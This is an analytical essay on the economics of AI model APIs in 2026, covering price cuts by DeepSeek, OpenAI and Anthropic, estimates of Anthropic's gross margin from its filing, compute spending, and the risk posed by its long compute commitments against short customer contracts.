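Cheap Chinese models put pressure on prices at the low end of the market. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026 at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cached input. The bug fix costs about 3 cents on that model. It cost 19 times as much on GPT-5.6 Luna in June, and costs less than twice as much on GPT-6 Luna. According to Woolf, OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task showed that it had to cut Luna's price, because at the original price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro.

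The Luna price cut appears to have won business, at least measured in tokens. In the week to 18 August, GPT-5.6 Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter, while Claude Opus 5 was ninth. But Opus 5's output cost $25 per million tokens and Luna's cost $1.20, so Opus 5 could easily have brought in more revenue.

Prices held up better at the top of the market. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same prices. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40. Prices therefore fell less where buyers had few adequate substitutes, as the commodity argument predicts.

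Computing costs fell too. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and that its price reflected this. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains where such savings can come from. A model reads a prompt in one parallel pass but writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the whole model from memory. Providers therefore process many customers' requests together, which spreads the cost of each fetch. If fetching the model costs 0.1 cents, the cost per customer is 0.01 cents with ten customers and 0.002 cents with 50. The saving is limited because the chips must also fetch each customer's own conversation, which grows as the task goes on.

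In the pricing rule, the rival's cost limits what a provider can charge, so a fall in the provider's own cost does not by itself explain a lower price. The provider has a reason to cut its price only if the rival's cost has also fallen, the provider's lead in quality has shrunk, or a lower price would bring in enough extra work to make up the difference. For the bug fix, Anthropic would need 74% more tasks to earn as much revenue from Opus 5.5 as from Opus 5.

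Both causes probably contributed. Cheaper computing let OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices without selling at a loss, and competition stopped them from keeping the savings. If PitchBook is right that any price cut beyond the cost savings comes out of gross margin, accounts for the last quarter of 2026 should show how much margin the companies gave up. The third-quarter accounts can't show this, because Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of September.

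### What is Anthropic's gross margin?

Anthropic's reported spending on computing and infrastructure grew much more slowly than its revenue until the summer of 2026. Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI* that the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
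|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$567 million |

The ratio in the fourth column is not a gross margin, because the computing bill includes training new models as well as answering customers' requests (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*).

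Press reports disagree about Anthropic's computing costs for the first half of 2026. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and computing for research at $9.7 billion, a total of $12.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for all computing. Sacra's figures support the lower total, since subtracting the third quarter from its nine-month figure also leaves $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion exceeds that total, so it can't consist only of computing. It may be Anthropic's total research spending, including salaries.

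The $2.4 billion is more plausible. With revenue of $16.3 billion, it gives a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But that margin depends on which costs Anthropic assigns to serving customers. A company might count computing for free users as marketing, for example, or leave out what it pays to the cloud companies that sell its models. If the entire computing bill had been spent on serving customers, the margin would have been 45%. The true margin for the first half of 2026 is probably between the two, and nearer to 85% if the $2.4 billion includes most of the cost of answering paid requests.

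How well Anthropic can withstand price cuts depends heavily on its margin. Suppose the price of a bug fix falls from $2.84 on Opus 5 to $1.64 on Opus 5.5, with no saving in computing. If the margin on Opus 5 was 85%, the fix cost Anthropic 43 cents, and the margin would still be 74% after the cut. If it was 45%, the fix cost $1.56, and the margin would fall to 5%.

The weaker third quarter is poor evidence of the effect of competition, because Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to this spending and to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Anthropic said only that short-term computing costs "significantly more" than the same capacity under long contracts. If the premium was 50%, it paid about $1.7 billion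 extra. Without that extra expense, it would have earned $2.07 for each dollar of computing, almost the same as in the second quarter.

Even the high estimate of gross margin leaves out Anthropic's largest cost, which is computing for purposes other than serving customers, mainly research and training. If Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, this other computing cost at least $6.5 billion, or 40 cents of every dollar of revenue. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so it is hard to treat this spending as an investment that pays off over many years, as companies often do. If Anthropic stopped training, its profits would rise sharply for a few months and then fall as customers moved to better models elsewhere.

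Anthropic's adjusted operating profit is calculated after deducting training costs, but not share awards or charitable donations. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that it was $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, or 10% of revenue. The adjusted margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Both are well above Twilio's operating margin of 3% in 2025 and well below AWS's 37% in 2024, although the Twilio and AWS figures are calculated after deducting share awards.

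OpenAI's accounts are less informative because they cover ChatGPT's free users as well as its API. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Nearly half of its spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Its API margin is not public, nor is the effect of the 2026 price cuts on that margin.

### Short contracts and long commitments

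Most of Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. Usage charges made up about 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, equal to about 75 days of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic's own obligations run much longer. It has agreed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, and roughly half of that falls due before 2031. By Tully's count, 70% of an earlier total of $630 billion could not be cancelled. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, just over four times its third-quarter revenue. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments to help cover its commitments.

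The five largest customers also provided about 25% of the revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $1.7 billion each on average. A customer of that size would save more than $80 million over nine months by moving half its work to a rival that charged 10% less, and the cost of connecting to a second provider would be trivial. Uber split its messages between suppliers for the same reason.

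Anthropic is relying less on these accounts. Customers outside the top five provided 79% of its revenue in the third quarter. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, up from 950 twelve months earlier. About 250 had spent more than $10 million.

Anthropic has tried to keep customers by offering cheaper tokens to those that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with minimum spending. In effect, it gives up some of the revenue it could earn today from its better model to create a switching cost that the API doesn't provide. A customer that has committed to spend $10 million has little to gain from moving that work to a rival, because it would have to pay Anthropic anyway.

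Cloud companies give Anthropic another route to customers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Businesses can add Claude to a contract they already have, which supports Azoulay and colleagues' emphasis on distribution. But the cloud companies own these marketplaces and also sell competing models. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much it pays them for selling Claude.

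Anthropic also has not disclosed how many tokens it sells or what each one costs to produce. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with oil companies, which have to report their production, prices and costs. Without these figures, investors can see that Anthropic's revenue grew, but not how much prices fell for each additional token it sold.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it might have to lower token prices. Its long commitments could make a price war worse. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that leases its planes in advance and has to pay for them even if seats are empty. Once the airline has committed to a flight, an extra passenger costs almost nothing, so it gains from selling an empty seat at any price above that small cost. Similarly, a model provider with idle chips can profit from an extra task at a price far below its average cost. If demand fell short of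 what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all planned for, the running cost *c*, which limits how far they can cut prices, would fall just when each had the most capacity to fill.

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had too little computing capacity and paid a premium for more, which discouraged deep price cuts. It typically orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of what it will be able to sell in 2027 depends on forecasts it made when its revenue was more than doubling every quarter.
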